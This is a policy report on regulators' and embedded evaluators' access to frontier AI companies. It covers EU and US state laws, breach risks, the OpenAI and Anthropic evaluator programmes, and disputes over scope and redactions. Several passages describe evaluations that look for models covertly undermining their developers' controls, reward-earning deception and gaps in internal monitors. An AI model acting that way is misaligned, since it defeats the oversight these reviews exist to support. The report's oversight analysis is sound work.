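Members of the public can request Commission documents under a separate EU law, Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission must refuse if releasing a document would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It should still release any part of the document that the exceptions don't cover. A journalist who asks for an unredacted model report is therefore likely to get a refusal or a heavily redacted copy, and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

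### California

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives officials much less. It applies to developers of the most powerful models and is strictest for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and of outside evaluators' role in them. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

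The state's Office of Emergency Services receives two kinds of confidential report. Large developers send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another agreed schedule. All developers covered by the law must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the state may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The state must consider the risk to trade secrets and public safety, but each new recipient makes a leak more likely.

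According to CalMatters, the public can't use California's open records law to get incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, or certain reports from employees. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents in anonymous, combined form. The anonymity may not hide much, because only a handful of companies are large enough to supply the figures.

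Under SB 53, developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they have to explain the redactions and, according to PolicyRisk, keep the unredacted version for five years, which preserves a record of what was removed. The law gives outside reviewers no right to read the full version, but California's Attorney General, who enforces the law, could seek it in an investigation.

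The law depends heavily on what companies choose to write. For example, an official who saw only a summary would not have caught the error in Anthropic's account of its staff survey. The law also defines incidents narrowly. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face break-in did not have to be reported, because the law covers death, injury and catastrophic risk, and leaves out some model behaviour during evaluations.

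Two more California measures from 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the organisations that verify or audit AI systems. They are more relevant to who is qualified to do a review than to what officials can see.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that one has occurred. California allows 15 days. The act puts a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which is used to holding companies' confidential records because it supervises banks and insurers. A shorter deadline gives earlier warning, but the first report will probably contain less. The investigators at OpenAI, for example, had no reliable account until a month after the break-in.

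Illinois's SB 315 instead relies on yearly outside audits, which start in 2028. Auditors can check most compliance claims from documents and interviews, and would rarely need the model weights. The main weakness is that the developer chooses and pays the auditors.

A federal law might replace all three. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require developers to publish information about their models, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits, with the heaviest duties on the largest companies. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original co-sponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November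 and a vote by the full House in December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, a member will have to introduce it again.

Under the bill, the government would license private organisations to verify companies' safety work and could revoke the licences of those whose work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that Andrew Freedman runs, campaigned for this model and supports the bill, but wants the government to have more ways of making companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". A licence could improve a verifier's position, because it would have to satisfy the government as well as its client.

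The office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-sponsor, told Saxena that the bill would "federalize" the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Developers would then send their reports to one government instead of several, which would leave fewer copies to steal. But state officials could stop receiving reports they get now, such as California's quarterly summaries.

| Law | In force | What it opens up | Who checks the company's account |
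|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Any document needed to assess compliance; the model, including its weights | Commission staff or experts they appoint |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Unredacted safety frameworks and model reports | Outside evaluators the company chooses, with exceptions; the AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Incident reports; regular summaries of risks from internal use | No outside check required |
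| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours | A new state office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Evidence that the company complies with the law | An independent auditor the company hires |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill only | Incident reports; evidence for independent audits | Verifiers licensed by the government |

### Many companies' secrets in one place

A regulator can compare reports from different companies, each of which sees only its own figures. If four developers send in reports and only one claims that its monitors catch every dangerous action, an official can ask that developer how it knows, or ask the others why their monitors don't. The regulator can also ask every developer to run the same test, which a reviewer who depends on separate invitations can rarely arrange.

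A regulator that collects secrets from a whole industry is an obvious target for hackers. In December 2020, the European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the EU, announced that hackers had broken into its systems. They had accessed documents that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted about their covid vaccine. In January 2021, the agency said that some of the stolen material had appeared online, and that the thieves had altered some of the correspondence before publishing it, in ways that could damage trust in vaccines.

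Forged documents could do similar damage in AI. Someone who stole a risk report could add a sentence saying the company knew its model was dangerous. Without a signature to check, the company would have to publish the confidential original to disprove it. The Commission requires electronic signatures on the documents companies send, and any later change invalidates the signature, so the company could have a neutral expert check the disputed copy. Many people would have read the forgery by then, though.

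Breaches also make companies less willing to cooperate. In April 2025, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told Congress that intruders had read staff emails that included highly sensitive information about the condition of banks. JPMorgan Chase and BNY, two of the largest banks, reportedly cut back the information they sent the agency electronically.

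When a regulator holds confidential material from several developers, one breach can expose all of them. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that five developers each have a 2 per cent chance of a serious breach in a given year, and that a regulator holding copies from all five has the same chance. If the breaches are independent, the regulator's copies roughly double the average number of companies exposed each year, from 0.1 to 0.2. They also raise the chance that all five are exposed in the same year from about one in 300 million to about one in 50.

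Regulators can reduce this risk by keeping less confidential material. The Commission can test a model through an interface on the developer's servers, so it has little reason to keep a copy of the weights. Officials could read the most sensitive training details in a reading room at the company and keep only a signed note of their conclusions. However, this would leave the regulator with less evidence if the company later disputed what the officials saw. As a compromise, the company could keep the full record under a legal duty to preserve it, as California already requires for redacted documents, and give the regulator a hash of the record. The regulator could then check that a document produced later is the one its officials read.

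The Commission has yet to explain how it would protect a powerful model. After OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber earlier in 2026, journalists asked what precautions the Commission would take. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that a spokesman promised the necessary security measures but gave no details, and couldn't say which EU bodies would get access. Developers are entitled to better answers before they hand over an unreleased model, and the Commission would do well to publish its security rules before its first compulsory evaluation.

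### Too few people to read it

The power to see everything is of limited use to a regulator without staff who understand the material. Pisonero Hernández reported before the enforcement powers took effect that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, about as many as the Huawei centre in Britain had for a single company. Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. US states with smaller budgets will struggle even more to recruit people who could earn far more at the companies those states oversee.

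A short-staffed regulator can save time by using outside reviewers' work. If METR has already spent seven weeks on part of a risk report, an official can read its unredacted findings in a day and use the regulator's legal powers to pursue the questions the company wouldn't answer. But the regulator should check who chose the reviewer and repeat a few of the tests, because a regulator that relies entirely on reviewers chosen by developers adds little to a voluntary system.

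### What the public learns when a regulator says nothing

If the AI Office asks a company about its security and then says nothing for a year, the public can't tell whether the answers were satisfactory, officials are still reading them, or the two sides are arguing in private. The company may encourage people to assume its answers were satisfactory. But the Office has good reasons for silence. A request for information doesn't mean that a company has broken the law, and naming the recipient could suggest that it has. Early publicity could also warn the company which documents investigators want next.

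The AI Office could, without revealing secrets, publish how many requests it has sent, on which subjects, how many companies replied in full and on time, and how many evaluations it has opened. It could also say when it has closed an inquiry. It could publish the names and detailed findings once the company has had time to fix any weakness.

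## Placing reviewers inside the company

An embedded reviewer works inside the company for weeks or months, near the people who write its documents, and can follow a question from one system to the next. A regulator, by contrast, usually starts from the documents the company sends it. Embedding is well suited to checking claims about conduct, such as "our monitors cover all internal use", because the evidence is scattered across logs, code and people's memories. The reviewer will also come across secrets that have nothing to do with the review.

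Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) extends METR's case for examining models before release by arguing that a model whose goals have gone wrong might tamper with the training of its successor. Charnock and colleagues add that embedding reviewers can be the safer way to show outsiders a sensitive system, because a company can impose stronger physical controls in its own building than over a remote connection.

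Charnock and colleagues also note that reviews take up reviewers' and staff time, which may slow other work, and that a company may fear outsiders will uncover misconduct that ends in a lawsuit. To save time, they suggest template contracts and a staff member to coordinate the review.

Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. US nuclear rules, for example, give resident inspectors much the same access to a plant as its regular employees have. These inspectors have a legal right to their access, whereas AI companies invite embedded reviewers and negotiate the terms.

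### What the companies promised

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that companies embed outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. He committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Charnock and colleagues record more general support from Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

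"Employee-like" is a loose standard, because employees of the same company can see very different things. Six days after the pledges, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter with a more precise one. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that reviewers have access to the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as the senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments, except for customers' sensitive data. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, and the heads of several organisations that hope to do the reviewing, such as Transluce and AVERI.

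On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

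The accord commits companies to less than the September pledges did. A company could meet it by hiring an auditor to check its controls, without giving anyone an employee's view of its systems. When OpenAI announced its first embedded reviewers in November, it wrote that the work would support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the company didn't mention Altman's pledge. He thinks OpenAI has plausibly met the accord but not the pledge, and hopes the first agreements will lead to something fuller.

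Anthropic's partnership with Accenture, also announced in September, brought in Faculty, an AI company that Accenture owns. Faculty's independence needs closer checking than a small non-profit's, because Accenture makes its money advising large businesses, including on AI. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter want embedded organisations to have no other significant business with the company they review. Anthropic could address the concern by publishing what it and Accenture buy from each other.

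### The summer pilot at OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried embedding on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to its offices to examine the system that monitors its internal agents. This was a separate exercise from the Hugging Face investigation, although the two overlapped. A Reuters report carried by CNA gives the terms:

- The researchers could see internal code and documentation, and speak to some technical staff.
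- Escorts accompanied both of them on site.
- They worked on devices issued by OpenAI, which never left the premises.

The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI was expanding its monitoring system during the review, so the researchers assessed it as it stood on 21 July. By the time the review became public in October, the system had changed. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment partly for this reason. If a company can't manage that yet, they suggest periodic reviews of flexible length, with extra ones after a serious incident. A return visit would also let reviewers test whether the company's fixes work.

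METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic in March had also found previously unknown vulnerabilities. The two pilots are good evidence that a skilled outsider can find real problems under strict physical controls. But the researchers looked only at selected parts of the company's monitoring, so the pilots provide little evidence about how well the arrangement would work for a whole company.

### The November agreements

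OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, named the four organisations in its programme. METR and Apollo Research had worked with OpenAI before. Transluce is a non-profit lab that studies how models behave and builds tools for examining them. Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpreting what happens inside models.

The reviews mostly concern alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. Several focus on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. The reviewers' terms are best documented for Apollo and Transluce, and a dash in the table marks missing information.

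| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | What misbehaviour have OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed? | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests detect bad behaviour? | How can OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs? |
| Length | Four months | – | Six weeks from early December | – |
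| Team | Six people | – | – | – |
| Models | Selected released and unreleased models; training checkpoints | Checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A handful, including at least one used only inside OpenAI | Models in training, including their internals |
| Data | Code, training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour | Transcripts from training and testing; monitoring records | Selected alignment tests, many past transcripts, safety case documents | – |
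| Staff they may approach | People OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | – | Researchers OpenAI has approved | – |
| Who approves the reviewers | – | – | OpenAI | – |
| Who decides on further requests | OpenAI | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access | OpenAI, with appeal to a board committee | – |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest team, six people working for four months. That is about 104 person-weeks, compared with six person-weeks in the summer pilot. The team is looking for subversion, meaning a model undermining the measures that keep it, or its successors, under control.

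Apollo's researchers get much more material than reviewers used to get before a release. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, it includes the results of reinforcement learning runs, the rewards the model received and, where available, its reasoning. A reviewer could use these to look for cases where the model's reasoning led to a deception that earned a high reward. On site, the researchers can also read some of the raw data and adjust the search when it finds the wrong things, which they could not do under Apollo's earlier proposal for remote grading.

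Access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

OpenAI chose the run that METR studies, but METR can decide what to look for in it, do its own searches and experiments, and change direction as it learns. Mother Jones points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. In October METR had suggested that reviewers of unreleased models should ideally get the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI and METR have also reached a preliminary agreement on a second review, of the company's monitors.

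Transluce is the most direct of the four about the limits of its access. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it acknowledges that it will see information that outsiders generally haven't, but adds that this access "is not comparable to “employee-level” or “employee-like” access". Transluce can ask for more during the six weeks. If OpenAI refuses, Transluce can appeal to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the board of the OpenAI Foundation. It can also go to the committee directly if the appeal isn't enough.

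Goodfire's work is closer to consultancy. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Under the Frontier Model Forum's distinction, the work is mostly supplementation, because it adds expertise that OpenAI wants. It may well make the models safer, but only the other three organisations should be counted as independent checks on OpenAI.

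### What the controls do to the work

AI companies worry that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters. The controls the companies want, some of which are still under negotiation, reduce that risk, but most also make the review harder.

**Observers.** A company employee escorts the reviewer round the building or sits in on the work. This stops the reviewer photographing a whiteboard or walking into the wrong meeting. But the observer also learns which leads the reviewer is following, and an engineer is unlikely to criticise a manager in front of the manager's colleague. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories want candid one-to-one conversations with staff. To satisfy both sides, companies could escort reviewers between rooms and leave them alone with staff for interviews.

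**Company devices.** Reviewers work only on the developer's laptops, which stay in the building, so a breach of the review organisation's network exposes none of the developer's material. But reviewers have to write up their work on site, and the developer may be able to read their drafts. Reviewers also depend on the developer for software, and if they can use only its tools, they may miss the same problems the developer does. Transluce obtained permission to use some of its own tools and tests.

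**Separation.** Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping reviewers physically apart from operations unrelated to the assessment. Reviewers overhear fewer secrets this way, but they also miss chance remarks that reveal a system nobody listed. Hearing such remarks is one of the best reasons for reviewers to work on site.

**Approval of the team.** OpenAI has to approve each Transluce employee before the pilot, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Mother Jones criticises OpenAI for having this power over many of the teams. Some screening is reasonable, since the reviewers will handle valuable secrets, but a company could stretch "conflict of interest" to cover someone who has criticised it in public. Review organisations could deter this by publishing how many people the company rejected, without naming them.

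**Bars on working at two developers at once** stop a reviewer from hearing about a training method at one company and discussing a similar problem at another days later. A bar on the individual is manageable, because a review organisation can send different people to each company. A bar on the whole organisation would be much worse. METR, for example, has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI and would have to give one up. Even with a bar only on individuals, nobody could compare the two companies' monitors at first hand.

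**Cooling-off periods.** Reviewers agree not to work at a rival for some time after they leave. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts. In a small field, cooling-off periods can greatly reduce the number of reviews. Suppose an organisation has twelve people who can do this work and sends teams of six for four months at a time, always to a different developer. It can staff six reviews a year. If each person must wait six months between developers, it can staff only two or three.

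The narrow ban on doing training work for a rival protects most of what developers care about without shrinking the pool of reviewers in this way. But it relies on reviewers keeping the developer's secrets at their next company, so a developer with an exceptionally valuable method may prefer to leave it out of the review.

### Talking to staff

A major reason to embed reviewers is that they can interview employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research non-profit Nightingale, says employees help reviewers find their blind spots. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, quotes her as saying that only two of the four organisations appear to be allowed to talk to employees.

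Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with staff on an approved list. If someone else approaches an Apollo researcher, the researcher has to tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI says reviewers can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

This rule protects OpenAI from an engineer who, trying to be helpful, explains something far outside the review. It also removes the employee's anonymity, and the employees most likely to seek out a reviewer are those with a complaint. Suppose an engineer believes that a team switched off a monitor to meet a deadline. An engineer on the approved list can explain this in an interview that OpenAI expects, but one who isn't on the list has to accept that the company will first hear that they approached a reviewer.

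Anthropic handled this better in 2025, when it let METR contact staff privately. Private correspondence later revealed the error in Anthropic's account of its staff survey. An approved list might not have stopped that exchange, but a requirement to notify the company first could have discouraged it.

Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This is a sensible guard against office gossip, but it makes interviews useful mainly as leads to other evidence. A reviewer who hears that the monitor was switched off should immediately ask for the system's logs for that week.

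None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack, according to Von Arx. Many companies hold much of their daily discussion on Slack, a messaging service, and its messages have an advantage over interviews because people wrote them at the time. If the claim under review is "we followed our own framework before release", a message from the night before release complaining that a test hadn't finished is better evidence than a manager's recollection three months later.

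Full access to staff messages would be hard to justify, because they mix safety discussions with customer data, private matters and unrelated research. A developer could instead give reviewers read-only access to particular channels, such as those for releases and incidents, for the relevant dates. Reviewers should also be able to see a list of all channels. If the company runs the searches itself, it may repeat the problem from the Hugging Face investigation, where its searches found what it already knew to look for.

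Relations with staff became more delicate when OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. The three later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation. After the November announcement, he called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

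OpenAI told NPR that it expects the programme to deepen over time. The report doesn't give the company's reasons for the dismissals, so it would be wrong to conclude that the three lost their jobs for supporting outside scrutiny. Whatever the reasons, reviewers lost a contact who knew how an earlier investigation had gone, and some remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions protect evaluators from retaliation, and agreements should also protect employees who answer reviewers' questions honestly.

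### The dispute over Apollo's access

The argument over the extent of OpenAI's commitment became public within three weeks. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

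Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, and that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports his reply, relaying TechCrunch. Chen said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He confirmed that by "largest" he meant the reinforcement learning run that had used the most computing power. Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused.

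Both accounts could be accurate. The largest reinforcement learning run is a great deal of material, and it is still one part of one model's training. Whether it is enough depends on the four claims that Apollo set out to check:

- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

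Records of a single run can support the claim about training, but only for that model and that stage. They contain almost no evidence about internal use, which is recorded in the logs of agents working for OpenAI's staff. If Apollo saw only the run, it could report on one claim but would have to leave at least one of the others open. Nightingale similarly predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

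The agreement divides the work into two stages, and Chen was talking about initial access. If OpenAI opens its records of internal use for the second stage, Meinke's complaint will be much weaker. If it doesn't, Apollo will have been right to object early, with more than three months left. Apollo would also benefit from wider access, and a public complaint puts pressure on OpenAI in the negotiations.

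METR is also studying OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Two teams on the same run can check each other's conclusions, but this leaves the company's other models and training runs with less outside scrutiny. OpenAI could reduce the overlap by letting one team choose a second run to study from a full list.

### Is a first phase a fair excuse?

OpenAI's main defence, as it told NPR, is that there are currently no standards for what an embedded assessment should include. It said it will share what it learns to help establish them. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, wrote that reviewers are getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

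OpenAI had several detailed proposals to draw on, although the industry has not agreed on a standard. The AI Evaluator Forum published its minimum conditions two months before the announcement, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 September, and METR's proposal followed in October. All three organisations ask for access close to that of staff who do similar work, which Altman had also promised. The lack of a standard explains why the paperwork is untidy and why four organisations each have their own terms, but not why OpenAI gave reviewers less access than it had pledged.

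The stronger part of the defence is that the programme is new. A company letting outsiders read its training records for the first time has reason to start with a few models and a short list of people, so it can check whether the logging works and whether reviewers keep to the rules before it widens access. No law forced OpenAI to do this, though it was under political pressure. ITPro reports that the announcement followed a lawsuit in which California accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. Lawsuits like that also make company lawyers wary of letting outsiders take notes.

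Transluce's agreement is the best evidence that OpenAI means to go further. The two intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, based on broader and deeper embedded access, though they haven't finalised the details. It is fair to call the current reviews a first phase if the second has a date and a wider scope. So far, Transluce's is the only one of the four reviews known to come close to that.

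### Telling real access from nominal access

An outsider can't see what reviewers see, but can check the terms and what happens under them. These are the most useful signs of real access:

- **Reviewers can do what comparable staff can do.** The agreement names an internal job, such as a senior alignment researcher, and explains every difference. A promise of "deep access" names nothing that anyone could check.
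- **The reviewer chooses some of the evidence.** This could be a random sample of sessions or a training run picked from a complete list. If the company selects every item, the review can only confirm what the company decided to show.
- **Refusals need a reason.** Charnock and colleagues recommend granting every request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should give to the reviewer. Reviewers should publish how many requests they made and how many the company turned down.
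- **Staff can speak privately.** Employees can contact reviewers without first telling the company, and reviewers can interview people whom management didn't suggest.
- **The reviewer has a route past management.** A review team that finds something serious can take it straight to the board or another oversight body.
- **Reviewers come back.** They test the repairs themselves and return when a new model changes the answer.
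- **Findings affect decisions.** Apollo warns that embedded reviews may not amount to much if their findings carry little weight when companies decide what to build. A delayed release or a changed training run is much better evidence of influence than a press statement thanking the reviewers.

A company can pass several of these tests and still keep reviewers away from its weakest system, so whether reviewers can choose their own evidence should count most. The length of a review matters less. The summer pilot found real faults in three weeks, and a longer review may achieve little if it covers the wrong records.

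On the published terms, Transluce has a route to the board committee and may report which requests OpenAI refused, but it has no private access to staff and cannot freely choose its evidence. METR can choose its own questions within one run. Apollo has more time and people, but its argument about scope is unresolved. Transluce's six weeks end in January 2027, and its report should include the first public count of OpenAI's refusals.

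## Agreeing what reviewers may publish

Most people will know a review only through its published report, so the agreement on what reviewers may publish determines how much the public gains from their access. If reviewers can't publish their concerns, a review can leave the public worse off than no review, because the company can still truthfully say that outsiders examined its models.

Before the review starts, the two sides should agree what the reviewers may publish, because neither side yet knows what the reviewers will find. Once a reviewer has found an embarrassing fault, everyone knows which side each clause favours, and it is too late for the reviewer to turn down the work. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

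### Advance sight of the draft

A company that reads a report before publication can correct factual errors and point out secrets the reviewers didn't recognise. The agreement should state whether the company may only read the draft, may comment on it, or must approve it.

METR limited the developers' control over what it published in its study of four companies in early 2026. It first wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public information that METR could use. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent all four a draft of the public report as notice and made minor edits in response to their comments, but none of them could block the report.

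A company's comments can also change a report. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, according to Reuters. They say that, beyond the non-public information OpenAI redacted, they removed nothing important to their conclusions. But emphasis affects what readers remember, and outsiders can't compare the two versions. Publishing the company's comments alongside the report would let readers judge how they influenced it. A deadline for comments would also stop a company from delaying publication by replying slowly.

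### Grounds for redaction

Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Nearly everything an embedded reviewer sees is non-public, so the wording covers almost the whole report. Apollo Research's clause, quoted by Mowshowitz, is slightly better. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, a company can usually find another reason to remove an embarrassing passage.

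As in a reading room, it is safer to allow deletions only on a closed list of grounds and to require a reason for each one. Reviewers may also have their own reasons for withholding details. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, the Canadian government's innovation department, advises evaluators to hold back details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or make the test less valid. Unpublished test questions are one example.

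Even a good list leaves hard cases, because the information a company most wants to protect may also be the best evidence of risk. The clearest example is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the deletions included the analysis of what might slow progress down.

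Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the deletions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other companies how to go faster, worsening the risks METR worries about.

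The safety argument is reasonable, but it supports the same deletions as Anthropic's commercial interest, and Anthropic decided both the safety and the commercial questions. A neutral expert could have read each passage and judged whether it would help a rival.

The redactions did not stop METR from criticising Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". Readers can't check that judgement, but they know that a reviewer who saw both versions disagrees with the company.

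### The right to say that something was redacted

Unless reviewers can disclose that their report was redacted, readers can't tell a complete report from one with its main finding removed. This problem arose in the pilot at OpenAI in July and August 2026. OpenAI received a full 61-page internal report, and METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. According to CNA, OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose that it had done so. The reviewers said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

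METR had already shown in 2025 that reviewers can describe what was redacted without giving secrets away. When a reader asked about its evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background to an interim report. He wrote that none of them had affected METR's conclusions.

METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had used its power to redact and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. A German translation of METR's statement appears in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

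A weaker version of this right covers only deletions that the reviewer considers important. In its study of four developers, METR mentioned a deletion only if it was highly relevant to the conclusions about risk. The companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, but these deletions did not meet that test. It would be better to publish the number of deletions and the reason for each, and then say which ones matter.

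### The right to say what the company refused

A redaction removes from the published report something the reviewers saw, while a refusal stops them from seeing it. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected Transluce's conclusions.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it without OpenAI's formal confirmation, which the agreement calls an attestation. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo has a similar right to say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers still wouldn't learn what the employee said, so a company that wants to hide a bad fact may prefer to decline.

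METR's study of four developers let any company leave without public notice before it had approved the use of its non-public information. METR offered this option partly to maintain good relations with the companies. The option may have helped persuade them to take part, but in a repeated study it would let a company with bad results withdraw without readers knowing.

Transluce also accepted a ban on publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will examine at least one such model, but its public findings will cover only released ones. If the released models rarely deceived anyone in its tests but the internal model often did, the public report would look reassuring, and readers would know only that Transluce had tested another model. An agreement could at least lift such a ban when the company releases the model, or allow a general statement about whether the internal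 model did better or worse.

### Escalation and the full version

Transluce can appeal to the board's Safety and Security Committee over redactions, as it can over access. The committee also receives the complete, unredacted findings, so the people who oversee the company can notice if the public version is misleading. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governing structure, so an agreement should also let a neutral mediator decide disputes, with a time limit after which the reviewers may publish a version that leaves out only the disputed passage.

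The known terms vary a great deal. A dash marks missing information.

| Review | What the company can do to the public report | Can reviewers disclose redactions? | Who receives the full findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four developers, early 2026 | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information; leave silently | Yes; METR noted those it judged highly relevant | Each company, in a private report |
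| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Redact sensitive information from a broad summary | No | OpenAI |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Yes, and whether the findings depended on them | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Yes, if they meaningfully affected the conclusions | OpenAI and the board committee |
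| Apollo at OpenAI, from late 2026 | Request redactions of confidential information; decline to confirm staff statements | Yes, and how they affect the conclusions | – |

A government could also receive the full version. Delivering it voluntarily to a national institute would be quicker than waiting for a regulator to demand the report.

### How the next invitation affects a report

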